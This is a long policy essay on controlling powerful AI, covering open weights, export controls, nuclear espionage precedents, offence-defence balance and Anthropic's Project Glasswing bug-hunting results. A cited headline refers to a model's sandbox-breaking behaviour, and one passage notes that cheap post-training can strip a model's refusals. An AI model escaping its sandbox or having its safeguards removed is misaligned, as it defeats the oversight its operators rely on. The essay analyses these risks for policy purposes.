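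Tiered release also needs cooperation between countries. If the United States rejects a model and another country approves one just as capable, Americans face much the same danger. Amodei therefore wants the tests to be global. He thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons, because it would suffer from them too.

### The case for stopping above a threshold

A stricter policy would end the publication of weights for every model above a certain level of ability, even without proof that a particular model is dangerous. The main argument for it is that a developer can delay publication but cannot reverse it. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post that sets out both sides, describes the danger as the loss of a gatekeeper who could keep criminals out.

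Delaying publication to study a model is worthwhile if the study prevents more expected harm than the delay costs. Suppose publishing a model would bring $1 billion a month in benefits, so a six-month delay costs $6 billion. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance the model would enable $200 billion of harm, and that six months of study would uncover the danger half the time. The delay then prevents $5 billion of expected harm, $1 billion less than it costs. If the chance of harm were 10%, the delay would prevent $10 billion, well above its cost. People who disagree about a threshold may therefore agree on the principle but disagree about the odds of harm or how much study could reveal.

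A permanent ban is harder to justify than a delay, because it gives up the benefits for good. It also leaves customers dependent on the few companies that can offer hosted access. Astral Codex Ten argues that an AI can truly be its user's property only if its weights are open. The June order against Anthropic showed the risk of using an AI without owning a copy.

The strongest practical objection is that one country's threshold might only change who publishes. R Street Institute argues that developers in Jakarta, São Paulo or Nairobi will use whatever is available rather than wait for Washington to settle its rules. This objection depends on another country publishing an equally capable model, so it would be much weaker if China adopted a similar threshold. China's October draft makes that more plausible than it was a year ago. But the benefits of openness would still be lost, and foreign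 users would then have two governments to worry about.

### What export controls can still reach

American rules have so far placed few restrictions on published weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains that a January 2025 rule would have required licences to export the weights of certain closed models but broadly exempted published ones. The government dropped the rule that May without enforcing it. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that a new rule formally repealed the 2025 rule in November 2026.

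Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a model's weights are published, but only at the right chokepoints. Whether a government can control something depends on who holds it.

| Point of control | What a government can do | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Copies people already have | Punish known misuse under other laws | **The copies themselves** |
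| Hosting sites | Order sites in its territory to remove a model | Foreign sites, private copies and file-sharing networks |
| Companies that sell hosted use of the model | Ban or license the service | People who run it themselves |
| Chips and remote computing | Limit large-scale use and the training of successors | Small-scale use |
| The developer's next model | Require a licence before publication | Developers in other countries |
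| Unpublished data, code and methods | Require a licence for transfer | What outsiders can infer from the weights |

The November rule, for example, requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that would give companies based in China and certain other countries remote use of more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is equal to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI estimates that the largest training runs for released Chinese models used about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations. Such a run would take about two years on 750 H100s running at 40% of their top speed. Running the finished model takes much less hardware. At half a byte each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 1.4 terabytes, which fits in the memory of 18 H100s, with a few more needed for working space. Chip controls can delay the next model or limit how many people use the current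 one, but they will not stop a determined group from running a copy.

A ban on American companies' use of Chinese models might protect American developers from competition, but attackers could ignore it. Amodei points out that the people most likely to misuse a model are not legitimate American businesses.

Controls on publishing weights would have to apply before release, and they would be crude. Just Security warns that a developer can't check every recipient's identity and still offer open access. It also notes that export controls do little about domestic misuse. An American criminal could download the model as easily as a foreign criminal could.

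Denying foreigners access to hosted models could also make open models more popular. A Lawfare article cites the open releases that followed within days of the June order as evidence that denial does not keep the United States ahead. Developers plan releases well in advance, so the timing alone does not show that the order caused them, but foreign customers had a new reason to try them.

### Who can use a published paper?

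Few readers of a research paper have the chips, data and engineers to make full use of it. Suppose a paper describes a method that halves the 2 × 10²⁵ calculations needed for a training run. The method could cut the run from about 58 days to 29 for a company with 10,000 H100s, and from 25 years to 12 and a half for a university with 64. The university can study the method and improve it in small experiments, but it still can't build the model.

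Publishing such a paper therefore helps rival companies and states most, because they have the means to use it. A terrorist group would gain almost nothing. The pattern is nearly reversed for published weights, which help people who could never have trained a model, while a leading developer that already has a better model may learn only a few design ideas.

Papers on training a model further after its main training are an exception. A method that teaches an existing model to reason better, or to stop refusing requests, may need only a few servers. Such a paper is of limited use to people without a good model, but once a developer has published the weights of a strong one, anyone with those servers can apply the method to it.

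## What do the historical precedents show?

In August 1945 the United States published an official account of how it had built the atomic bomb. Few readers had the means to use it, but the Soviet Union did, and Soviet spies had already been inside the project for years. Nuclear weapons, communications satellites and encryption all raised the question of whom to share them with long before AI did. The historical record is better evidence of what leaked and how than of what would have happened under a different policy.

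### Two spies in the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs, was about as closed as such a large project could be. Security staff listened to telephone calls and read the mail at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs. The historian Wellerstein (2015) points out in *Why spy?* that they caught no spies there.

A nuclear explosion needs a critical mass, which is enough uranium-235 or plutonium to sustain a chain reaction. Uranium-235 has to be separated from the much more common uranium-238, while plutonium is made in a reactor. The simplest bomb fires one piece of uranium-235 into another. That method does not work with plutonium, so Los Alamos developed its most valuable design secret, implosion, which uses explosives to squeeze a plutonium core. The critical mass falls with the square of the density, so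 doubling the density cuts the plutonium needed to a quarter.

Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist who had fled to Britain, joined the British bomb programme in 1941 and offered its secrets to the Soviet Union the same year, according to MI5's *Klaus Fuchs*. He had handed over more than 570 pages by the time he reached New York in 1943 with a team of British scientists, according to Retrospect Journal's *I Never Saw Myself as a Spy* (2024). In the United States he passed information to a courier, Harry Gold. In his confession, in The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs confesses*, he said he had first meant only to tell the Soviets that the bomb project existed. They asked for more, and he eventually gave them the principle of the plutonium bomb, which he called the worst thing he had done.

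Fuchs kept spying from Harwell, Britain's atomic research centre, until early 1949, although MI5 had investigated him and found nothing incriminating. Codebreakers exposed him by deciphering wartime Soviet messages. He confessed in January 1950 and received a 14-year sentence.

Theodore Hall, the youngest physicist at Los Alamos, was 19 when he approached a Soviet representative in New York in 1944 and offered to help. His former Harvard roommate, Saville Sax, acted as his courier. The Los Angeles Times' *Spy Suspect Says He Feared Nuke ‘Monopoly’ in 1944* reports that two journalists who studied the case concluded that Hall, not Fuchs, had been the first to reveal implosion. The deciphered messages exposed Hall too, but he was never tried, because he did not confess and prosecutors could not use the messages without revealing that the United States had broken the code.

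Having two sources made the design much more useful to Moscow, which had to consider that American counterintelligence might have planted it. If Soviet scientists had given each source an independent 20% chance of being false, the chance that both were false would have been 4%.

Neither Fuchs nor Hall began spying for money. MI5 quotes a later head of the service, who called Fuchs's motives "relatively speaking pure", although Fuchs did eventually accept payment. The Spokesman-Review reported that Hall said in 1997 he had feared an American monopoly of atomic weapons, particularly if a depression followed the war. Wellerstein is suspicious of this explanation because it came so long afterwards, and he thinks Hall's ego as a clever teenager may have mattered too.

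However, earlier evidence supports Hall's account. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a study supported by the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, quotes notes from the KGB's archives. The notes record Hall arguing in 1944 that the Soviet Union needed to know about the bomb so that nobody could blackmail it at a peace conference. They are a later copy of a Soviet record, but they make it unlikely that Hall invented the motive in old age.

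Spies made up less than 0.1% of the Manhattan Project's employees, according to the same study, yet they passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material. In an AI laboratory with 2,000 staff, 0.1% would be two people. Compartmentalisation kept most of the project's workers from learning what they were building, but it did little to stop leaks by people who worked on the design itself.

General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, worried that Congress would discover its huge budget and cut it off, so he put more effort into preventing leaks at home than into finding disloyal staff. The FBI and army intelligence divided the work of catching spies and disliked each other. The project also could not be too selective, because many of the best physicists had left-wing sympathies. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, had many left-wing connections, so a rule strict enough to exclude Fuchs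 might have excluded him too.

### How much time did the spies save?

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, a copy of the American plutonium bomb, on 29 August 1949, four years after the first American test. David Holloway, a leading historian of the Soviet programme, thought that Soviet scientists could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence. If so, the spies saved two or three years, between a third and two-fifths of the six or seven years the project would otherwise have taken from August 1945, when Stalin ordered an all-out effort.

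Other estimates of how much time spying saved the Soviet bomb project are similar or lower. The Federation of American Scientists cites estimates of about two years for the atomic spies as a group. For Fuchs alone, History Revealed's *Klaus Fuchs* calls two years a conservative figure. History Today's *Catching Fuchs*, by Rodric Braithwaite, a former British ambassador to Moscow, cites a range of six months to two years. Braithwaite also notes that in 1946 the CIA expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953, so the American forecast was not far off.

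Michael Gordin, another historian, doubts that spying saved any time, because Soviet scientists checked and reworked everything they received. Wellerstein thinks the saving is very hard to measure. But Gordin accepts that stolen information removed a great deal of uncertainty. For example, if Soviet scientists working alone had an even chance of finishing in 1949 or 1953, a stolen design that guaranteed a bomb in 1951 would have saved no time on average, but it would have removed the risk of waiting until 1953.

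Holloway's estimate seems more likely than no saving at all, because checking a design is usually easier than inventing one. But it is a historian's judgement, and it depends on the Soviet Union having excellent physicists who could use what they were given.

*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that even if spies sped up the Soviet bomb only slightly, the consequences could have been large. Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 but agreed in 1950, partly because he thought the Soviet bomb would deter the United States. Without the spies, the Korean War might have started later or not at all. But by 1950 the communists had also won the civil war in China and American combat troops had left Korea, so Stalin might have changed his mind even without a bomb.

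These figures do not transfer directly to AI, because a thief cannot save more time than the victim's lead, and leads in AI are much shorter than the American lead in 1945. A stolen idea could therefore save a close rival months at most, although a few months may matter more in a field that moves so quickly.

### What the United States published itself

The Smyth Report, the official history of the Manhattan Project, appeared five days after the bombing of Hiroshima. It described the methods of separating uranium and producing plutonium in general terms but left out sensitive details such as how implosion worked.

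Groves supported publication partly for democratic reasons and partly to protect secrets. Tens of thousands of people had worked on the project, and journalists were already asking questions. A single official account would show former employees exactly what they could discuss and what they still had to keep secret. Officials also believed the Soviet Union would soon learn most of the contents anyway.

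Groves's critics replied, probably correctly, that an outline could save a rival a great deal of time. According to Gordin, Soviet managers used the report as a checklist of problems to solve and as an introductory textbook for thousands of engineers. They learned from it which approaches had worked, and could guess from its omissions which had not. The spies then filled some of the gaps, but Groves had judged the report as though it were the Soviets' only source.

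An AI company that publishes a general account of its methods faces the same difficulty. It may leave out the most valuable details, but it cannot know which of them a rival has already stolen or worked out. The Smyth Report is therefore good evidence that an outline can help a capable state. It provides little evidence about terrorists or criminals, who could not have built a uranium separation plant however clear the instructions were.

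The bombing of Hiroshima revealed one of the biggest secrets, that an atomic bomb could work. Scientists who opposed tighter controls argued in the late 1940s that this had been the only real secret. Wellerstein describes the opposing view, held by generals such as Groves, that secrecy was useful if it made a rival spend more time and money, even if it did not last forever. On that view, a Soviet bomb in 1949 did not show that secrecy had failed, but it would count against anyone who had promised a permanent monopoly.

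### Britain is let in, shut out and let back in

Britain began serious work on an atomic bomb before the United States did, but it lacked the resources to finish. In the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt agreed to combine their countries' efforts. Neither country would use the bomb against the other, and each needed the other's consent to use it against anyone else or to share information with a third country. A joint committee in Washington oversaw the arrangement. British scientists could work at Los Alamos, but they had less access to the large plants that produced uranium and plutonium.

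The agreement also brought Fuchs to the United States. Groves accepted Britain's assurance that its scientists had been vetted, so weak British screening also exposed the American project. But keeping Britain out would not have kept the secret, because Hall, an American, revealed implosion independently.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended the nuclear partnership between the United States and Britain by barring the US government from sharing nuclear weapons information with any other country. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in 1944 to continue full cooperation after the war, but their wartime agreements were secret and most members of Congress did not know about them. While Congress was debating the bill, news broke that Alan Nunn May, a British physicist, had spied for the Soviet Union in Canada, which made it easier to argue against sharing with anyone.

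Britain built a bomb despite the cut-off. Its government secretly decided to do so in January 1947 and tested one off the coast of Australia in October 1952. William Penney, the scientist in charge, and several of his colleagues had worked at Los Alamos, and they still had the knowledge they gained there after Congress cut off new information.

The act probably slowed Britain's nuclear programme and made it more expensive, though no one can separate its effect from that of post-war shortages. It also had one clear security benefit, because Fuchs went on spying from Harwell until 1949 and would have had more American secrets to pass on if the partnership had continued. His exposure damaged the prospects for restoring the partnership. Paradowski (2024) notes that the case strained British-American nuclear cooperation, and Britain introduced more intrusive vetting partly to reassure Washington.

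Britain had some bargaining power in the meantime, because it and the United States had bought up uranium ore together. In 1948 the United States wanted more of Britain's share. Britain gave up that ore and its right to be consulted before the United States used the bomb, in return for a limited exchange of information. An ally that controls an essential supply, as the Netherlands does with chipmaking machines, could bargain in a similar way.

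By the end of 1957, Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb, and the Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, had made the United States more willing to cooperate with its allies. Congress amended the law, and the United States and Britain signed the Mutual Defence Agreement in July 1958. The amended law let an ally receive the most sensitive weapons information only if it had already made substantial progress on its own weapons. Britain qualified because it had spent 12 years developing nuclear weapons, which the 1946 act was supposed to discourage.

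An ally that lost access to American AI could draw the same conclusion and build its own model to improve its bargaining position. The June 2026 directive lasted 18 days rather than 12 years, so it gives allies much less reason to start an expensive national programme. But both episodes show that an American promise of access can depend on people who never agreed to it. Roosevelt's promises did not bind Congress, and a company's contract with a foreign customer does not bind the president.

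### How Khan got the centrifuges

The next major nuclear leak after the Manhattan Project came from a civilian business, Urenco, which Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands set up in the early 1970s to enrich uranium for power stations. Urenco used centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate uranium-235 from the heavier uranium-238. The same machines can enrich uranium further for a bomb.

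Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined a Dutch subcontractor of the consortium in 1972. In 1974 his employer asked him to help translate German documents about an advanced centrifuge, and he spent 16 days at the enrichment plant in Almelo. India tested a nuclear device that May, and Khan offered his help to Pakistan's prime minister a few months later. He left the Netherlands in December 1975 with centrifuge designs and information about the parts suppliers.

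The leak fits the weakest-link calculation for allied sharing. German engineers had developed some of the best technology, but Khan got access to it through a Dutch subcontractor. The Netherlands had no nuclear weapons programme and guarded the work more like a valuable industrial process than a military secret. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* attributes Khan's motive to nationalism, which is much more widespread today than Fuchs's loyalty to international communism.

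Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Khan's network also sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, so a single leak from one partner eventually reached several countries that the partners would never have chosen to supply. But the buyers did not benefit equally. Libya bought designs and equipment for years and gave up in 2003 without a working enrichment plant. It had too few people who could turn the designs into a reliable factory.

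Libya's failure supports the view that stolen AI research is most useful to organisations with their own engineers and chips. We can't infer much from it about stolen weights, because they take far less expertise to use.

### INTELSAT kept the rockets back

Communications satellites are a more encouraging precedent for sharing. In 1964 the United States led the creation of INTELSAT, an international satellite organisation, because it wanted to win influence in developing countries during the Cold War and keep its lead in the technology. Members owned the satellites jointly and used them for telephone calls and television. More than 60 countries eventually had ground stations.

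The organisation shared some parts of the technology freely and withheld others.

| Part of the system | Who had it |
|---|---|
| Use of the satellites | All members |
| Designs and training for ground stations | Shared widely, even with the Soviet Union and Cuba |
| Ownership and profits | Divided among members |
| Votes | About 60% for the American company Comsat at first, later cut to 40% |
| Launch rockets and sites | **Kept by the United States**, until France developed its own |

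Rockets were the most sensitive part of INTELSAT because a rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can be adapted to carry a warhead. All INTELSAT launches took place in Florida until 1983. Cheap access to the shared satellites gave most countries less reason to pay for their own rockets.

Members had more say than a foreign customer of an American AI company does. Even when Comsat held most of the votes, important decisions also needed the support of members holding another 12.5%. European governments still complained that the arrangement favoured American aerospace companies, and their pressure helped reduce Comsat's share.

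In the early 1970s, the United States agreed to launch Symphonie, a Franco-German communications satellite, only if its owners did not use it commercially. That persuaded France to lead the development of Ariane, a European rocket that first flew in 1979 and was carrying INTELSAT's own satellites by the mid-1980s. The United States had controlled launch, the most dangerous part of the system, for about two decades, but its restriction on one ally's satellite helped to end that monopoly. France's response resembles Britain's response to the 1946 act.

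INTELSAT looks most like hosted access to AI, because its members used a system that they could not build. But making telephone calls through a satellite did not help a country learn to build rockets, whereas a rival with access to a hosted AI model can distil it, using its outputs to train a model of their own.

The United States also had a lead of several years in communications satellites, so other countries had good reason to accept its terms. An AI developer whose rivals are months behind has less bargaining power.

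### Encryption published everything except the keys

In 1997 NIST, the American standards agency, invited cryptographers from anywhere in the world to propose a new encryption method. It published the 15 designs that met its requirements and let experts try to break them. In 2000 it chose a design by two Belgians, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. Their method became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which now protects most of the world's online payments.

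NIST controlled the final choice of encryption method, but the method itself was public. Users of the method keep only their keys secret, and one bank's key doesn't help anyone read another bank's messages. Publishing the method therefore let thousands of experts look for flaws without giving thieves access to anyone's data.

Another standard showed how a participant can abuse an open process. In 2006 NIST approved Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had promoted. An international standards body adopted it too. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever had chosen certain numbers in the design might be able to predict its output and so read messages that depended on it. NIST withdrew its support only after reports in 2013, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had planted a backdoor.

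Public scrutiny exposed the problem within about a year, which is good evidence for openness. But the standard stayed in place for another six years, and finding the flaw helped little until someone with authority over the standard was willing to act. The affair also damaged trust in the agency. In 2018 the same international body rejected two more of the agency's encryption designs, partly because some delegates no longer believed the agency's assurances.

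Encryption is a good model for sharing safety tests and security tools, which usually remain useful when everyone can see them. It is a poor model for publishing powerful weights, because they have no separate key to keep secret. The weights themselves are what a developer might want to keep from an attacker.

### Where the nuclear analogy breaks down

Nuclear weapons remain the most popular comparison for advanced AI, though the comparison holds only for some questions. Policymakers may also copy the Manhattan Project deliberately. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a US congressional commission's 2024 recommendation for a similar programme to develop artificial general intelligence.

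| | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| What spies can take | Designs and know-how | Those, **and the finished model** | Nuclear history is a better guide to stolen ideas than to stolen weights |
| What limits a thief | Uranium, reactors and factories | Chips, electricity and engineers | Controls on hardware can buy time |
| Who builds it | States | Mostly companies | Sales provide lawful access and more ways to leak |
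| What the owner can count | Material and warheads | Chips, but not secret copies of weights | Inspectors cannot confirm that every copy is gone |

#### Copying

Nobody could copy the material in a bomb, so the Soviet Union had to make its own. Wellerstein points out that making this material was most of the work of building a nuclear weapon. Alan Nunn May gave the Soviets a sample of uranium-235, but it weighed only 162 micrograms. A critical mass is tens of kilograms, equal to hundreds of millions of such samples.

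Stealing a model's weights would be more like stealing a finished bomb that the thief could copy. The historical estimates of two or three years saved therefore apply only to a thief who steals research and still has to train a model.

#### Companies

FAS (2026) reported that participants in a discussion of AI and nuclear weapons saw a basic difference in their origins: states developed and controlled nuclear technology, while private companies drive AI research for commercial reasons. Unlike the Manhattan Project, these companies have to let customers use their products to earn money.

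Commercial development also changes who might become a spy. The Manhattan Project's spies risked decades in prison or execution, which deterred most people who cared only about money. Penalties for stealing a company's secrets are usually much lower, and Linwei Ding, for example, received a short sentence. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* therefore predicts that money will be a stronger motive in AI. It also suggests that some researchers might leak secrets because they believe software should be open, which would make them more like Fuchs and Hall.

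#### Chips and uranium

The closest parallel may be between chips and uranium ore. The United States and Britain tried to buy up the world's high-grade ore, and Groves expected the Soviet Union to need as long as 20 years to build a bomb, partly because he thought it lacked uranium. Soviet ore was too poor to make a uranium-235 bomb quickly, but good enough to produce plutonium. A plutonium bomb needed implosion, and Fuchs and Hall weakened the control on materials by leaking the design.

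The same could happen with chips. If a rival needed 100,000 chips to train a model in 100 days and export controls held it to 50,000, training would take 200 days. Stealing a method that halved the computing power needed would bring that back to 100 days. A government that neglects either security at AI laboratories or controls on chips therefore gets less benefit from the other.

Chips should be easier to control than uranium in some respects. Only a few factories can make the most advanced chips, while uranium exists in many countries, and the Soviet Union soon found more in Central Asia and Eastern Europe. Chips also become outdated, so a country that stockpiles them has to keep buying. But companies can rent chips in another country over the internet, which was not possible with uranium, and most buyers want chips for ordinary business.

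### What spying means for an AI race

*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* draws a tentative conclusion from this history, which is that people worried about catastrophic AI accidents should usually want to prevent espionage, whichever laboratory it would help. Its argument has three steps:

1. A developer with a large lead can afford to spend time on safety, while one with a rival close behind may cut corners.
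2. Spying shortens the lead and makes the competitors more hostile to each other.
3. Spying therefore makes a dangerous mistake more likely.

The study's argument relies partly on a mathematical model of an AI race by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In their model, danger is greatest when the competitors are hostile, know about each other's progress and are nearly level. In a later model by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, hostility also increases danger, but a close race can sometimes be safer than an uneven one, because a competitor that is far behind may take greater risks when it has no other chance of winning. The study acknowledges this but gives more weight to the extra hostility that spying causes.

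One critic who replied to the study rejected this use of models because they left out sabotage, sanctions and even war, which a government might try if it thought a rival was about to win. The critic also doubted that spying adds much hostility, since even allies spy on one another, and pointed out that the leading project has to know it is ahead before it can relax. If every project were secret and none spied on the others, each might assume it was behind.

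The author replied that a laboratory can keep its techniques secret while revealing what its models can do. Competitors would then know who was ahead without learning how to catch up. That would answer much of the criticism, but the critic asked how anyone could make such disclosures honest and credible, and the exchange ended there. A company might exaggerate its progress to attract investors or understate it to avoid regulation. Outside evaluators whom rivals trusted could check some of these claims.

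In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that much of the danger in the race to general AI comes from a long period in which governments don't know how close anyone is and may miscalculate. If she is right, spying that reveals only a rival's progress could calm a race, though spying that transfers the rival's methods could still make it closer.

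The study and its critics also differ over what matters most about AI's commercial side. One reader thought it should have said more about how easily civilian AI can be turned to military use, since a laboratory that sells to everyone gives spies more ways in. The author agreed that the difference was important and offered Khan as an example. Another reader suggested that companies might spy less than governments because they can't use blackmail or threats as easily, though this wouldn't help a company targeted by a government.

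The study's most contestable claim is that spying will matter less if developers can make better AI simply by using more computing power, because there would be fewer brilliant ideas to steal. That is reasonable for research ideas, though a rival could still use stolen knowledge about data or engineering. But model weights are more worth stealing when training costs more.

The study's case for the remedy is more tentative than its account of the problem. Secrecy can keep safety researchers from understanding a system, and strict vetting can drive away people a laboratory needs. The United States deported the Chinese-born rocket engineer Qian Xuesen in the 1950s over unproven allegations of disloyalty, and he went on to build China's missile programme. His case shows that wrongly excluding someone can also help a rival, though not that vetting is useless.

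Secrecy is hard to remove once institutions have grown up around it. Wellerstein, whom the study quotes, thinks secrecy makes most sense for information that others are unlikely to discover independently, that could do far more harm than good and that the owner can control. The unreleased weights of a dangerous model could meet all three conditions, but others would independently discover many research ideas within months.

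## Does wider access help defenders more than attackers?

Wellerstein thinks secrecy makes most sense for information that could do far more harm than good. That test is hard to apply to a model that finds software flaws, because a hospital can use it to repair a flaw and a criminal can use it to break in through the same one. Researchers use the term "offence-defence balance" for the question of which side gains more.

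### The case for each side

Supporters of diffusion, or wide access, argue that it lets more people find and fix flaws, and that defenders don't have to depend on a gatekeeper that might refuse or withdraw access. They also expect attackers to gradually run out of flaws to exploit, because a flaw becomes useless to them once everyone has installed the fix.

Experience with the Firefox browser partly supports this. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Firefox's maker, Mozilla, said that each round of work with Anthropic's models had left "fewer, subtler bugs to find", according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). But he also said that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's discovery figures. A stronger model can find flaws that earlier ones missed, so defenders have to repeat the work with each generation.

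The main argument for restriction is that an attacker needs only one success, while a defender must stop every attack. If a company has 100 serious flaws and a 98% chance of fixing each one in time, the chance that at least one remains is about 87%. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang adds that defenders can't fully trust unreliable AI tools in the systems that attackers most want to reach. For example, a power company can't install a repair that works one time in ten, even though a criminal can use an attack with the same success rate by discarding the failures.

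The attacker's advantage shrinks after the break-in. An intruder may still have to find the valuable data, gain permission to read it and copy it out unnoticed. If an attack takes six steps and defenders have a 30% chance of spotting each one, the attacker goes undetected about 12% of the time. Wider access to AI could therefore help defenders who use it to watch their networks, even if they can't fix every flaw.

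### Five questions from 2020

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe set out an influential framework for this problem in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). Computer security experts had debated for decades whether to publish software flaws, and many had concluded that publication usually helped defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe warned that AI researchers could not assume the same about their own work. Software flaws can usually be patched, but many harmful uses of AI exploit people and institutions, which are much harder to fix.

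Their framework comes down to five questions, which give different answers for software and biology.

| Question | A flaw in common software | An engineered virus |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get the knowledge anyway? | Often, as other models improve | Less certain |
| Can attackers use it? | Yes, with a computer and some skill | Only with laboratory skills and materials |
| Can many people work on a defence? | Yes, including volunteers | Mostly specialists |
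| Does a good defence exist? | Usually | Perhaps not yet |
| How fast can the defence spread? | Days with automatic updates, but years for some old equipment | **Months or years** |

A software company can test a patch in an afternoon and send it to millions of computers overnight. Vaccine developers have to test a vaccine on people, manufacture it and deliver it to each person. They also may not be able to start until they know which virus they face, whereas a programmer can search for flaws before anyone attacks. Amodei's warning that a vaccine would take years even in the best case is therefore a much stronger argument for restricting AI's biological abilities than for restricting all AI.

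Laboratory work is difficult enough to stop many people from using what they learn, which is an argument for openness. But that protection weakens if a model can also guide a novice through the work.

Fraud is another field without a quick fix, because no patch can stop someone from trusting a convincing voice. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) cites increases of 135% in social engineering (tricking people into giving up money or access) and 260% in voice phishing since people began using ChatGPT, though the timing doesn't prove that AI caused them.

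Guo and colleagues updated the analysis for cybersecurity and found that AI had helped attackers more than defenders, partly because few defenders were using it to sort and repair flaws. They expected attackers to keep the advantage in the short term but thought defenders could eventually overtake them, and they recommended giving defenders access first. Their review predates the models of 2026. Companies now use AI to write many repairs, but there are still too few people to check and install them.

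### Who got Claude Mythos

Defender-first access is meant to provide the benefits of diffusion without arming attackers. A developer gives its model first to people who protect important systems, and they try to fix as much as they can before attackers get a similar model.

The best-documented trial is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026 with an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

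| Date in 2026 | What changed | Who gained access |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Launch | About 50 organisations |
| 2 June | First expansion | About 150 more, in over 15 countries |
| 21 August | Mythos 5 added to Claude Security, a code-scanning product | Business customers, who receive findings and suggested fixes |
| 6 October | Three levels of vetted access | Security teams that apply and qualify |

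The June expansion added power, water, healthcare and communications companies, among others. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency reportedly got access too (*Financial Times*, cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations*, 2026).

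Partners at first worked under confidentiality rules that they had requested. Tech Brew reported that in May, Anthropic began letting them share findings and advice with other companies and the public. Until then, a hospital outside the programme could benefit from a partner's repaired product but couldn't get the partner's findings or advice.

### Thousands of flaws, hundreds of fixes

The partners found flaws quickly. By 22 May they had found more than 10,000 that they rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's first progress report, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox. Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 the partners had fixed.

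The record is better for open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself. Anthropic (2026) publishes figures on a public dashboard, which it last updated on 2 November. A message on the open-source security site Openwall (2026) quotes the early figures.

| Stage | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 97 | **629** |
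| Fixes as a share of reports | 6% | 12% |

After nearly seven months, maintainers, the people who look after a program's code, had released fixes for about one in eight reported flaws. Anthropic warns that users may not have installed those fixes. The number of possible flaws is a weaker measure of the danger, because most have had no outside review. Security firms had checked 6,376 of them and judged 94% to be real, but that share includes some that others had already reported and some that maintainers are unlikely to fix.

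VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, is much harsher. In its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity counts only 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's detailed ledger, 15 more than in September. The ledger appears incomplete, since the dashboard lists 629 fixes and Garrity himself traced 442 officially catalogued flaws to Anthropic. His criticism still has force, because even 629 is a small share of the total.

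Garrity also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws. He takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But one would also expect a low count if defenders had fixed the most useful flaws first, so the count doesn't settle whether the programme worked.

Repairs are slow mainly because people have to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is, write a fix and check that it breaks nothing else. Serious flaws found by Mythos took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. The dashboard's 5,087 reports cover 680 projects, an average of about 7.5 each. At two weeks per report, a maintainer handling that many one at a time would need about 15 weeks, and many projects have far more.

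Companies that fix their own code have moved faster than open-source projects. In Claude Security's first three weeks, customers used Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. The 97 open-source fixes took longer to accumulate, even though a stronger model, Mythos, had found the flaws. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to open-source fixes usually depending on volunteers. The comparison supports wider access, at least to models that are good at finding and repairing ordinary flaws but less able to attack.

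A separate open-source effort suggests that people who find bugs can help by supplying fixes. Trail of Bits, a security company, lists 2,036 possible bugs reported across 70 codebases. Maintainers had accepted fixes for 466 of them, or 23%, and another 213 fixes were waiting for approval. The 23% is almost twice Glasswing's share, though a smaller group of projects may have been easier to help.

### OpenAI's restricted cyber models

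OpenAI's Daybreak programme also gives vetted defenders more access than the public gets. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had started by inviting organisations, while OpenAI was already vetting both organisations and individual researchers. In October, Anthropic introduced three levels of access, which brought the two companies' approaches closer together.

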